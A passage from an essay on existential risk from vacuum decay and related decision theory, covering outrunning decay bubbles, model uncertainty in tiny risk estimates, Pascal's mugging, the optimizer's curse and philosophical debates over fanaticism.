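Commenters on Stone's post questioned both his list and his assumption that settlers would act independently. One thought that an advanced civilization could detect and destroy self-replicating weapons before they grew strong enough to threaten it. The commenter also thought that defence would more likely than not have the advantage in space warfare, because a distant attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a small target, which can spoil the aim by moving unpredictably. If this is right, several of the ten entries are not galactic risks. Vacuum decay still is, because there is no known defence against it, and the commenter was especially worried about it.

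The commenter also objected that Stone's 50% for vacuum decay was close to the survey's figure for metastability, while the survey's figure for the ability to cause decay was much lower. Stone answered that the 50% was his own estimate. One respondent had persuaded him that if the vacuum is metastable, sufficiently advanced technology could certainly cause it to decay. The example of the impossible black hole was a reply to this claim. If the claim is not certain, Stone's figure should fall, perhaps to the essay's 25% or below.

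Other commenters expected people to find ways to enforce a ban, for instance by sending AI monitors with every group of settlers. If the monitors failed independently, keeping the total risk below 1% in 100 million star systems for a billion years would require the monitors in each system to have no more than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of failure per century. But monitors with the same design would not fail independently, because a fatal flaw in one might be present in all of them. If the design were sound and every copy stayed intact, they would all work. Uniform monitoring replaces many small risks with one larger risk that people can study before anyone leaves. However, a system able to stop every dangerous experiment could also enforce a tyranny.

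Monitoring would be easier if causing decay took enormous resources. An accelerator powered by a whole galaxy's stars would be hard to hide. The *n* in Stone's calculation would then be the number of groups controlling a galaxy instead of individual star systems, and within the Milky Way it might be one or even zero. If a small laboratory were enough, *n* would include every settlement.

Aliens would limit what any human policy could achieve. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* notes that if extreme particle collisions were feasible, every civilization in the universe would have reason for concern, because one could destroy the others. Stone thinks that if aliens exist, they will probably doom the future whatever humans do. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound is somewhat reassuring because it covers any catastrophe that doesn't depend on human activity. But it assumes a steady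 rate of catastrophes, and would do little to constrain the risk from civilizations that are only now becoming able to cause decay.

### Outrunning a bubble

No one can escape a bubble once it is close. In 2015, the physicist Ashoke Sen proposed that people could survive vacuum decay by spreading so far apart that the expansion of space would keep a bubble starting in one settlement from ever reaching the others. *Destroying the universe* models how much of a civilization this would save.

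Suppose that settlers spread at the speed of light and that some of the galaxies they settle cause decay as soon as they arrive. Let *N* be the expected number of such galaxies in the whole reachable region, and measure distances as fractions of the farthest distance light can ever travel. A bubble destroys a given galaxy only if the settlers' journey to the place where it starts, plus the bubble's journey from there to the galaxy, comes to less than 1. For a galaxy at distance *r* from home, the places that meet this condition form an ellipsoid that fills (1 − *r*²)/8 of the reachable region. The galaxy's chance of survival is therefore

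*e*^(−*N*(1 − *r*²)/8).

At the frontier, where *r* is 1, survival is certain, because a bubble that starts behind the settlers travels at the same speed as they do and never catches up. The Milky Way, at *r* = 0, has the lowest chance of survival. Averaging over all reachable galaxies gives the following shares.

| Expected number of decays (*N*) | Share of settled galaxies that survive | Chance that the Milky Way survives |
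|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 64% | 29% |
| 100 | 11% | 4 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | Practically zero |

For large *N*, the surviving share is about 12/*N*. If each of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies has a one-in-a-million chance of causing decay, *N* is 20,000 and about 0.06% survive. That would be a catastrophe, but 12 million galaxies would remain, far more than the 55 in the Local Group. Judged by the number of galaxies alone, even reckless expansion at this speed would be better than never leaving the Local Group. But settlers would not reach most of the surviving galaxies for roughly 150 billion years, by which time all but the smallest of today's stars will have burned out.

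Settlers who travel too slowly might save almost nothing. If decay takes some time to arrange after they arrive, they can travel slightly below the speed of light and still stay ahead of the bubbles, because the expansion of space shortens the reach of a bubble that starts late. In the model, their average speed, including every stop to build new ships, must be about 94% of the speed of light if the delay is a billion years, and 99.994% if it is a million. Below the required speed, bubbles can overtake even the frontier, and the surviving share falls exponentially as *N* grows.

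## How much probability to give physics nobody has found

Physicists are far less sure of the Standard Model at untested energies than their estimate of 1 in 10⁶⁰⁶ for vacuum decay suggests. Anyone using the estimate in a decision has to judge how likely it is to be wrong, and how likely vacuum decay would be if it is. They have to make the same two judgments about new physics they hope for, because it also depends on present theory being wrong.

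### What a small reported probability leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the two judgements into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* be the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether *A* is true. A safety report can estimate only P(*X* | *A*).

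Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have a chance of just 1 in 1,000. The reader's overall probability is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would have changed the answer very little.

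A flaw in an estimate may lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for radioactive heating, which no one had discovered yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear bomb understood the relevant theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons when they had expected at most 8.

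Serious errors are common enough to matter at these odds. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In theoretical physics, Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, translated a widely cited 2006 paper into Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, and found that its main theorem was false. The 2006 paper gives conditions under which a hypothetical pair of Higgs fields has a lowest possible energy. Tooby-Smith chose it partly because an error seemed unlikely, and it was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to check this way. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it makes near-certainty about any single theoretical paper hard to defend.

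### The collider case

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that would convert every atomic nucleus they touched into strange matter. An influential analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The reported figure would then account for most of the risk only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, was less than 1 in 1.5 million.

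The collider's safety case did contain a flaw, because its version of the cosmic-ray argument ignored the fact that only survivors can make such an argument. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk, 1 in 10¹² per year, was lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden a danger in this case.

Ord and colleagues then consider the Large Hadron Collider, whose destruction of the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*) has to be below

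1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

Further independent arguments can reduce the doubt. The collider's safety analysis gives three reasons not to fear microscopic black holes. Several theories imply that they would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that matter could stop. Any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because a new theory of gravity could undermine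 more than one of them.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that analysis, has spoken of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance that all the arguments fail is only one in a million, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 10⁻³⁴ for the overall risk to be that low.

### A guess inside the formula

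The corrected probability depends on P(*X* | not *A*), which is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to give it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who face an unavoidable choice have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason to guess, but some guesses are better than others. P(*X* | not *A*) should be close to the probability someone would have given *X* without the argument, because learning that the argument is flawed puts them roughly back where they were before reading it. P(*X* | not *A*) should often be low, because many errors make little difference. Tooby-Smith, for example, expects the false theorem to have little effect on later work, since it fails only in borderline cases.

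Ord and colleagues also answer the worry that their formula would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two risks cancel out. The risks need not cancel exactly if only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, because a difference of 1 in 10¹⁵ between the two probabilities changes the expected loss by only 8 millionths of a life. With Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives at stake, the same difference changes it by 10⁴³ lives.

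The formula can also set an upper limit on the probability of new physics. Let *X* now be the discovery of laws that allow infinite value, and *A* the soundness of Sandberg and Manheim's argument that no such laws exist. P(*X* | *A*) is then zero, so P(*X*) can't be greater than P(not *A*). If their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of discovering such laws is at most 1 in 1,000. Manheim replied to critics that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways, which amounts to saying that P(*X* | not *A*) is small as well. But an upper limit on the total probability doesn't determine how to divide it among laws that would allow a thousand, a million or a trillion times the known resources.

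### A tail that takes over

Suppose someone is 90% confident that known physics gives the right figure for the resources a civilization could use, and spreads the other 10% over larger amounts, each 1,000 times the one before and a tenth as likely.

| Resources (known amount = 1) | Probability | Contribution to expected amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10³ | 0.09 | 90 | 90.9 |
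| 10⁶ | 0.009 | 9,000 | 9,091 |
| 10⁹ | 0.0009 | 900,000 | 909,091 |
| 10¹² | 0.00009 | 90 million | 91 million |

Each row contributes 100 times as much as the one above it, so the last row included always supplies about 99% of the total. The expected amount is about 9,000 times the known amount if the rows stop at 10⁶, 91 million times if they stop at 10¹², and infinite if they never stop. The answer therefore depends on the cut-off, even though the rows from 10¹² upwards have a combined probability of only 1 in 10,000.

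The total stays finite only if the probability falls by a factor of more than 1,000 per row. If it falls by a factor of 2,000, each row contributes half as much as the one above, and the expected amount is about twice the known one. The history of physics gives some reason to doubt such a steep fall. Relativity's two-billion-fold increase over the energy from burning petrol is roughly three rows. Someone in 1890 whose probabilities fell by a factor of 2,000 per row would have given an increase of three rows a chance of about 1 in 8 billion. But one such discovery is very little evidence about the chance of an increase by a factor of 10³⁰.

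### Simple laws with enormous consequences

A general rule for assigning probabilities might determine how fast the tail should fall. The best-known candidate favours simplicity by halving a hypothesis's probability for every bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A 20-bit hypothesis therefore starts with a probability of about one in a million. The rule covers laws that nobody has conceived, as long as some program could simulate them.

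In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that the stakes of a hypothesis can grow much faster than its complexity. A stranger claims that our world is a simulation and threatens to use his powers outside it to kill an unimaginable number of people unless he is paid $5. In a later version, he offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) of lives. If each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, this penalty might offset a claim about 10¹⁰⁰ lives, since describing the stranger's world could well take more than 332 bits, and 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Offsetting a googolplex would require a description of about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, but a very short program can define a googolplex.

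De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the problem goes beyond muggers. Suppose someone gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits the evidence so far, and these probabilities never fall below some positive function that a computer can calculate. Suppose also that a computer can calculate how good or bad each outcome is, and that there is no limit to these values. Then the expected value of every untried act is undefined. The proof has four steps:

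1. List all the programs in order, and let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs produces.
2. No computable function can keep up with *B*(*n*). If one did, a program could use it to calculate a number larger than any that the program itself produces, which is a contradiction.
3. The probabilities stay above a computable function, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset *B*(*n*).
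4. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, positive or negative, to the expected value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms never settles down.

If a computer can calculate a value function, its expected values are guaranteed to be defined only if the function is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) calls a bounded function perhaps the simplest solution, but also mentions the alternatives of using a value function that no computer can calculate or considering a smaller set of hypotheses. The smaller set could exclude all physical laws that allow more than some fixed amount of resources, but then no evidence could ever establish those laws.

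Even when the value function is well defined, there may be no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should take a certain action eventually, but always does better by waiting one more step.

### The leverage penalty

Another response is to treat large stakes as improbable before considering specific evidence. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) discusses a leverage penalty, which sets the prior probability of being able to affect *N* lives at about 1/*N*. The expected number of lives affected is then about *N* × 1/*N* = 1 however large *N* is, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. De Blanc's theorem also does not apply under this penalty, because dividing by *N* lets probabilities fall faster than any computable function.

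The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a reason for such a penalty in the discussion of the 2007 post. If *N* people exist, and at most ten people's decisions settle what happens to any one person, then at most about ten people can hold power over all the rest. Someone who knows nothing about their own position should therefore assign a probability of no more than about 10/*N* to holding such power.

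If the number of lives at stake is proportional to the resources in the table, applying the penalty means dividing each probability by the amount in the first column and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The expected amount is then only about 1.1 times the known amount.

The penalty must be combined with the simplicity rule. With the penalty alone, the possibilities of a googolplex lives, a googolplex and one, a googolplex and two, and so on would each add one expected life, making the total infinite.

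Yudkowsky tests the penalty on a case in which a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data exactly. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for computing and create about a googolplex of people. Anyone alive now who affects humanity's survival would then affect all those lives, so a colleague who applies the penalty gives the equations a prior probability of around one in a googolplex. Overcoming that prior would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, and the senses supply perhaps a million bits per second, so the colleague has to reject the equations however well they fit. This is hard to accept, because what our descendants could do with dark energy seems to have no bearing on whether the equations describe it correctly.

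Stakes on the scale of known physics don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ lives of a century each, and that its fate depends on the 10¹¹ or so people who have lived on Earth. The prior chance of being one of those people is around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around the room provides enough evidence if almost nobody else in the history of the universe will have such experiences. So the penalty is no reason to dismiss estimates like Bostrom's.

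Yudkowsky notes that evidence can still guide action when the stakes are larger. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The probability that he can save *N* lives rises from 1/*N* to 10⁹/*N*, so paying him saves a billion expected lives, whatever *N* is. The physicist's colleague could act on the equations in the same way while remaining almost certain they are false.

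Yudkowsky finds that state of mind unsatisfactory. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start again. The mugger in his dialogue objects that someone who would be persuaded by such evidence must already give the claim a probability far above 1/*N*. Yudkowsky replies that only real evidence can justify the revision, and that a mind with limited computing power may be inconsistent in this way. This is sensible advice for someone who sees the sky open, but it doesn't answer the mugger's objection for someone deciding now whether to look for new physics, because the expected value of looking depends on how likely the search is to find such evidence.

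Hanson's reasoning suggests a better answer to the physicist, because it limits the chance of being in a position of control without necessarily making the equations less likely to be true. If a googolplex of people will exist, far more of them may hallucinate or simulate the physicist's experiences than really live at the start of history. The physicist can then believe the equations and doubt that the future depends on anyone in the room. But this assumes that one should reason as if one were a random draw from everyone who will ever exist, which is disputed.

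The counting argument also fails if many people have power over everyone. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* described a series of simulated worlds in which perhaps one person in a billion can affect a googolplex of others. Vacuum decay could be similar. If a small laboratory were enough to cause it, every settlement could destroy all the others, so such power would not be rare. Yudkowsky described the problem as "wide-open".

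### Choosing the most valuable physics

People who look for the scenario that matters most face a further problem, which *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines in business decisions. Estimates contain random errors, so the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated. The paper's simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option chosen will, on average, be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

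Errors about cosmic resources can span many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's and Ćirković's estimates of the lives lost to delay differ by more than eight orders of magnitude. Suppose three physical theories really allow the same resources, and the error in the estimate for each theory has a standard deviation of eight orders of magnitude. On average, the highest estimate will then be too high by 0.85 × 8, or nearly seven, orders of magnitude.

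When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the curse also leads to worse choices. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between well-studied and speculative charities that were equally good on average, but the estimates for the speculative ones had errors four times as large. Picking the highest estimate selected a speculative charity 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

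Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, keeping only a fraction

*α* = 1 / (1 + (*σ*ᵥ/*σ*ᵤ)²)

of its distance from that average, where *σ*ᵥ is the typical size of the errors and *σ*ᵤ is how much the true values vary. Suppose the average is zero and the true values have a standard deviation of 100 lives. An estimate of 200 lives with an error of 50 keeps 80% of its value and falls to 160. An estimate of 500 with an error of 200 keeps 20% and falls to 100, so the ranking reverses.

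For undiscovered physics, nobody knows either *σ*, and the formula assumes bell-shaped distributions, which have much thinner tails than those in the table above. Averaging over several models doesn't solve the problem because, as a commenter on titotal's post pointed out, the most extreme model still dominates the expected value. Selection also begins before anyone makes a comparison, because a theory that would multiply the value of the future by 10³⁰ attracts more attention than one with no such effect.

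### What a credence could rest on

Past discoveries are one basis for setting this probability. The pessimistic induction gives reason to expect present theories to change, but the probability should depend on how often such changes have loosened a practical limit, and by how much. A fair count would include discoveries that tightened limits or left them unchanged, and would not start from the most spectacular cases.

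A credence should also reflect how many independent arguments support the limit and whether anyone can describe a mechanism for exceeding it. Evidence can support or undermine a proposed law that makes predictions, but not the bare possibility of some unknown law. Experts have little to go on in judging that possibility, which may be why the physicists surveyed about causing vacuum decay mostly answered either zero or at least 90%. The starting credence should not be so low that no possible observation could raise it to a serious probability.

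A decision also depends on whether an act would change the outcome. A 1% credence that new physics will multiply the available resources favours a particular research programme only if there is also evidence that the programme makes the discovery, or its good use, more likely.

These considerations can help set probabilities for thousandfold or millionfold increases, but they hardly constrain the rest of the tail. Suppose two people agree on the first three rows of the table, but in each later row the first divides the probability by 10 and the second divides it by 2,000. They disagree only about possibilities to which neither gives more than 0.1% in total, and no existing evidence can show who is right. Yet the first expects an infinite amount of resources, while the second expects about 18,000 times the known amount.

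## Fanaticism and the pull of speculative physics

Whether such disagreements about remote possibilities should affect what anyone does depends on whether a large enough benefit can make up for any improbability. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 to give away. One charity would spend it on bednets and save one life for certain. The other does speculative research on computers made of positronium. Positronium, an electron bound to its antiparticle, will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers might run blissful minds forever. There is a tiny chance that the research will succeed with this donation but fail without it. Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's Wager, because Freeman Dyson proposed computing with positronium in an unpublished 1981 lecture.

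Expected value theory favours the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. It would do so even if the bednets saved a billion lives. Infinite prizes raise problems of their own, so Wilkinson defines fanaticism using finite ones:

For any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* such that a gamble that yields *V* with probability *ε* and nothing otherwise is better than getting *v* for certain.

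Fanaticism is the view that for any guaranteed value *v* and any probability *ε* above zero, however small, there is a prize *V* large enough that an *ε* chance of winning it is better than getting *v* for certain. If value has no upper limit, expected value theory implies fanaticism, because the gamble has a higher expected value than *v* whenever *V* is above *v*/*ε*. But someone can be a fanatic without maximizing expected value, for example by taking the gamble only if the prize is at least *v*/*ε*².

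Known physics may not allow payoffs that large. If the research has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, it would have to save more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives when it succeeds to have a higher expected value than saving one life for certain. Bostrom estimated 10⁵⁸ lives, and Krauss and Starkman's limit on computation would allow about 10⁹³. If that limit holds, the bednets have the higher expected value, so expected value theory can favour the research only because the limit might not hold.

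### Theory A and Theory B

A thought experiment by a critic of longtermism makes the laws of physics themselves the gamble. A cosmic disaster is about to destroy the Earth, and people have time to build only one machine to prevent it. Physicists are 99% sure of Theory A, under which only Machine A would work. They give the other 1% to Theory B, under which only Machine B would work. Theory B would also permit travel slightly faster than light, which would make the future many orders of magnitude more valuable. If *V*ᴬ and *V*ᴮ are the values of survival under the two theories, the expected values are

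Machine A: 0.99 × *V*ᴬ, and Machine B: 0.01 × *V*ᴮ.

Machine B has the higher expected value if *V*ᴮ is more than 99 times *V*ᴬ. People who maximize expected value would then build it, accepting a 99% chance of extinction instead of a 1% chance.

Slightly faster travel would not by itself make the future that much larger. The volume within reach grows with the cube of speed, so ships would have to travel at about 4.6 times the speed of light to reach 99 times as much. But any other theory that has a credence of 1% and implies a future more than 99 times as valuable would lead to the same choice.

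Rejecting fanaticism doesn't avoid this result, because 1% is not a tiny probability. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a billion but otherwise maximized expected value would still build Machine B. The result does depend on assuming that value grows in proportion to resources and that each machine works under only one theory. The second assumption may rarely hold for real measures against extinction.

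### Intuitions and the long run

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* regards cases like Dyson's Wager as apparently obvious counterexamples to expected value theory. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. When asked by researchers, many people considered a medical operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Barrett accepts that such intuitions can be biased but still defends a moderate theory that rejects fanaticism.

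The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to maximizing expected value because people live only once. It may work well over a very long run of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so if everyone accepts such bets, some will eventually win. This reply is good for independent gambles, but Sandberg and Manheim noted that bets on the laws of physics don't average out.

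### The devil's tickets

One argument for fanaticism reaches the gamble in small steps, without assuming expected value theory. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1%. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

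Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles must accept at least one of three unwelcome conclusions:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, makes a tiny chance of a large enough prize better than any finite good that is certain.
- Timidity sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability.
- Intransitivity allows *A* to be better than *B*, and *B* better than *C*, without *A* being better than *C*.

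The proof assumes that timidity is false, so a larger prize can always make up for a slight reduction in probability. A finite number of slight reductions leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If betterness is transitive, the last gamble in the chain is then better than the certain prize at the start.

Some philosophers reject transitivity, most prominently Larry Temkin. Wilkinson thinks the best arguments against it involve several kinds of value, such as the length and quality of a life. These arguments have less force when only the number of equally good lives varies.

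Most critics of fanaticism accept timidity instead, usually by capping value. Once a prize is close to the cap, a larger one adds too little value to justify any extra risk. Wilkinson concedes that this reply to the devil has no obvious drawback beyond being somewhat counterintuitive.

The devil also needs an unlimited supply of prizes. Suppose he starts with one life saved for certain and multiplies the number by ten at each trade. If at most 10⁹³ lives are possible, he runs out after 93 trades, when the gamble still has a 91% chance of success. By offering only 1% more lives each time, he could make about 21,500 trades and bring the chance down to 1 in 2 billion. But giving up 0.1% of the probability is less obviously worthwhile for 1% more lives than for ten times as many. The argument is most persuasive when each prize is much larger than the one before, and known physics allows only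 a short chain of such prizes.

Wilkinson also argues against timidity using a principle about scale. If one gamble is at least as good as another, this should remain true when every outcome in both becomes, say, 100 times as valuable. Suppose someone would not give up 100 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of any number of lives. If a large enough prize would persuade them to give up one certain life at the same odds, then multiplying every outcome by 100 reverses their preference, which violates the principle. If no prize would persuade them to give up even the smallest certain benefit, then there must be two almost equal probabilities such that no number of lives at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

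A defender of bounded utility will reject the principle about scale. Someone might reasonably risk one life for an even chance of saving three, but refuse to risk all of humanity for an even chance of three times as many people. Wilkinson answers that each extra life is worth the same no matter how many there already are. That claim is about the value of outcomes and leaves open how cautious people should be when gambling with them.

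### People in distant galaxies

Another argument starts from the idea that a choice shouldn't depend on people it can't affect. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) calls a strong form of this idea separability. Under separability, if *X* is better than *Y*, then *X* plus some unaffected background is better than *Y* plus the same background, even if nobody knows what the background contains. Beckstead and Thomas use separability to defend the links in the devil's chain. The table gives an example with made-up numbers of happy lives.

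| | Case 1 (90%) | Case 2 (1%) | Case 3 (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| *Y* | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *X* and the galaxy | 1,010 | 0 | 0 |
| *Y* and the galaxy | 10 | 10 | 0 |

*X* is clearly better than *Y*, since it offers a much higher chance of many more lives. Separability then implies that *X* and the galaxy are better than *Y* and the galaxy, which means that a 90% chance of 1,010 lives is better than a 91% chance of 10. The same construction works at lower probabilities, so a series of these comparisons leads to fanaticism. Anyone who rejects one of the comparisons has to accept that what they should do depends on a galaxy they can't affect.

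Russell replies that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone rejects. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose *W* is the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 or more lives instead of dollars. *X* and *Y* are two games with the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller. The contradiction takes three steps:

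1. *W* dominates both *X* and *Y*. By separability, creating *W* lives here and another *W* lives in a distant galaxy is therefore better than playing *X* here and *Y* there.
2. An extra coin can link the games. On heads, *X* creates 1 life and *Y* creates 2*W* − 1. On tails, they swap. Each still has the right probabilities.
3. *X* and *Y* together then always create 2*W* lives, exactly as many as the supposedly better option.

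The conflict arises only if there is no limit to how many lives a gamble might create. A physical limit would remove the conflict, but also the enormous potential benefits that make fanaticism matter.

Wilkinson relies on a weaker principle, background independence, under which adding the same fixed outcome to two options never changes their ranking. Without this principle, the choice between bednets and research could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Russell's coin trick doesn't refute it, because the trick requires an uncertain background and the principle covers only known ones.

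To get from background independence to fanaticism, Wilkinson considers someone who thinks a certain benefit *v* is at least as good as a chance *ε* of any prize. Let *B* be the value of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which nobody knows. For any total *u* smaller than the prize, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to bring the total up to *u* if

*ε* × P(*B* < *u*) ≥ P(*u* − *v* ≤ *B* < *u*).

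The left side is the chance that the background falls short of *u* and the gamble pays off. The right side is the chance that the background falls short of *u* by no more than the certain benefit. If the uncertainty about *B* is wide enough, the inequality holds for every *u*, and with a large enough prize the gamble stochastically dominates the safe option. A Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much fatter tails than a normal distribution, works if its width is at least *v*/*ε*. If the certain benefit is one life and the gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying off, the width must be at least a billion lives.

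This person must therefore prefer the gamble now. But by background independence, they know they would stop preferring it if archaeologists found out what *B* was, whatever the answer. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational and thinks it better to accept fanaticism. The number of inhabited planets is uncertain too, and Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that this uncertainty is wide enough to justify many gambles with one-in-a-billion odds, and probably many with much longer odds. If so, people who reject fanaticism but accept stochastic dominance would still have to take many long shots.

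Wilkinson's objection assumes that one gamble can't be better than another now if learning the answer to some question would leave it no better, whatever the answer. But fanatics violate this principle. Take a St. Petersburg game whose prizes grow so fast that a fanatic prefers playing it to receiving any one of its prizes, even with an extra life added. Run the game twice, independently, and add one life to the result of the second run. The second run is now better by stochastic dominance. But a fanatic who learned its result, whatever it was, would prefer the first run, whose result is still unknown. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* accordingly lists the principle on both sides of the debate. Together with stochastic dominance it refutes fanaticism, but adding background independence gives an argument for fanaticism, so the three can't all be true. Russell finds neither the separability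 argument he targets nor Wilkinson's persuasive, but says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

### A million small losses

Critics of fanaticism could go further and require the opposite preference. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a general requirement of this kind leads to cyclic preferences. He points out that most real choices involve small changes to moderate probabilities. A donor might lower the risk of extinction from 20% to slightly less, and neither probability is tiny. A general anti-fanaticism must therefore rank some sure benefit above any sufficiently small change in probability, however much is at stake.

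Suppose someone always prefers one extra life for certain to a one-in-a-million shift in probability. There are a million equally likely possibilities, and 1,000,001 people survive in each. A trade adds one survivor in every possibility and then removes 1,000,001 survivors in just one of them. The person accepts, because the life gained is certain and the loss has only a one-in-a-million chance. They then accept the same trade for each of the other possibilities. After a million trades, the number of survivors in every possibility is

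1,000,001 + 1,000,000 − 1,000,001 = 1,000,000.

They have made a million supposed improvements and are certain to end up with one survivor fewer.

Tarsney's proof assumes that preferences shouldn't be circular, that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and that for every outcome there is a better one. He considers the ban on circular preferences the easiest assumption to dispute. Someone who disregards only probability shifts below 1 in 10¹⁵ could complete a circle only after at least 10¹⁵ trades, so nobody could exploit them in practice. He still thinks the drawbacks of dropping the ban are too great. He recommends a middle position, in which people may leave some gambles and guaranteed benefits unranked against each other.

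His argument supports work on extinction more strongly than work on speculative physics. In Dyson's Wager, the prize has a tiny probability whatever the donor does. People with a bounded utility function can reject that gamble without having cyclic preferences.

### How much longtermism depends on tiny probabilities

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests whether longtermism needs fanaticism even without new physics. He compares two uses of $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the risk of extinction. He assumes that all human work over the next 1,000 years could raise the chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that work, it raises the chance by

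*p* = 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The benefit lasts only until some later event makes it irrelevant. Another catastrophe might destroy civilization anyway, or another species or aliens might have taken humanity's place if it had died out. If such events happen at a rate *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. Tarsney combines this probability with two models of the future.

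In the steady-state model, humanity stays in the Solar System for up to 500 million years and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. If *v*ᴱ is this annual value, the expected value of the grant is

*p* × ∫ *v*ᴱ *e*⁻ʳᵗ d*t*.

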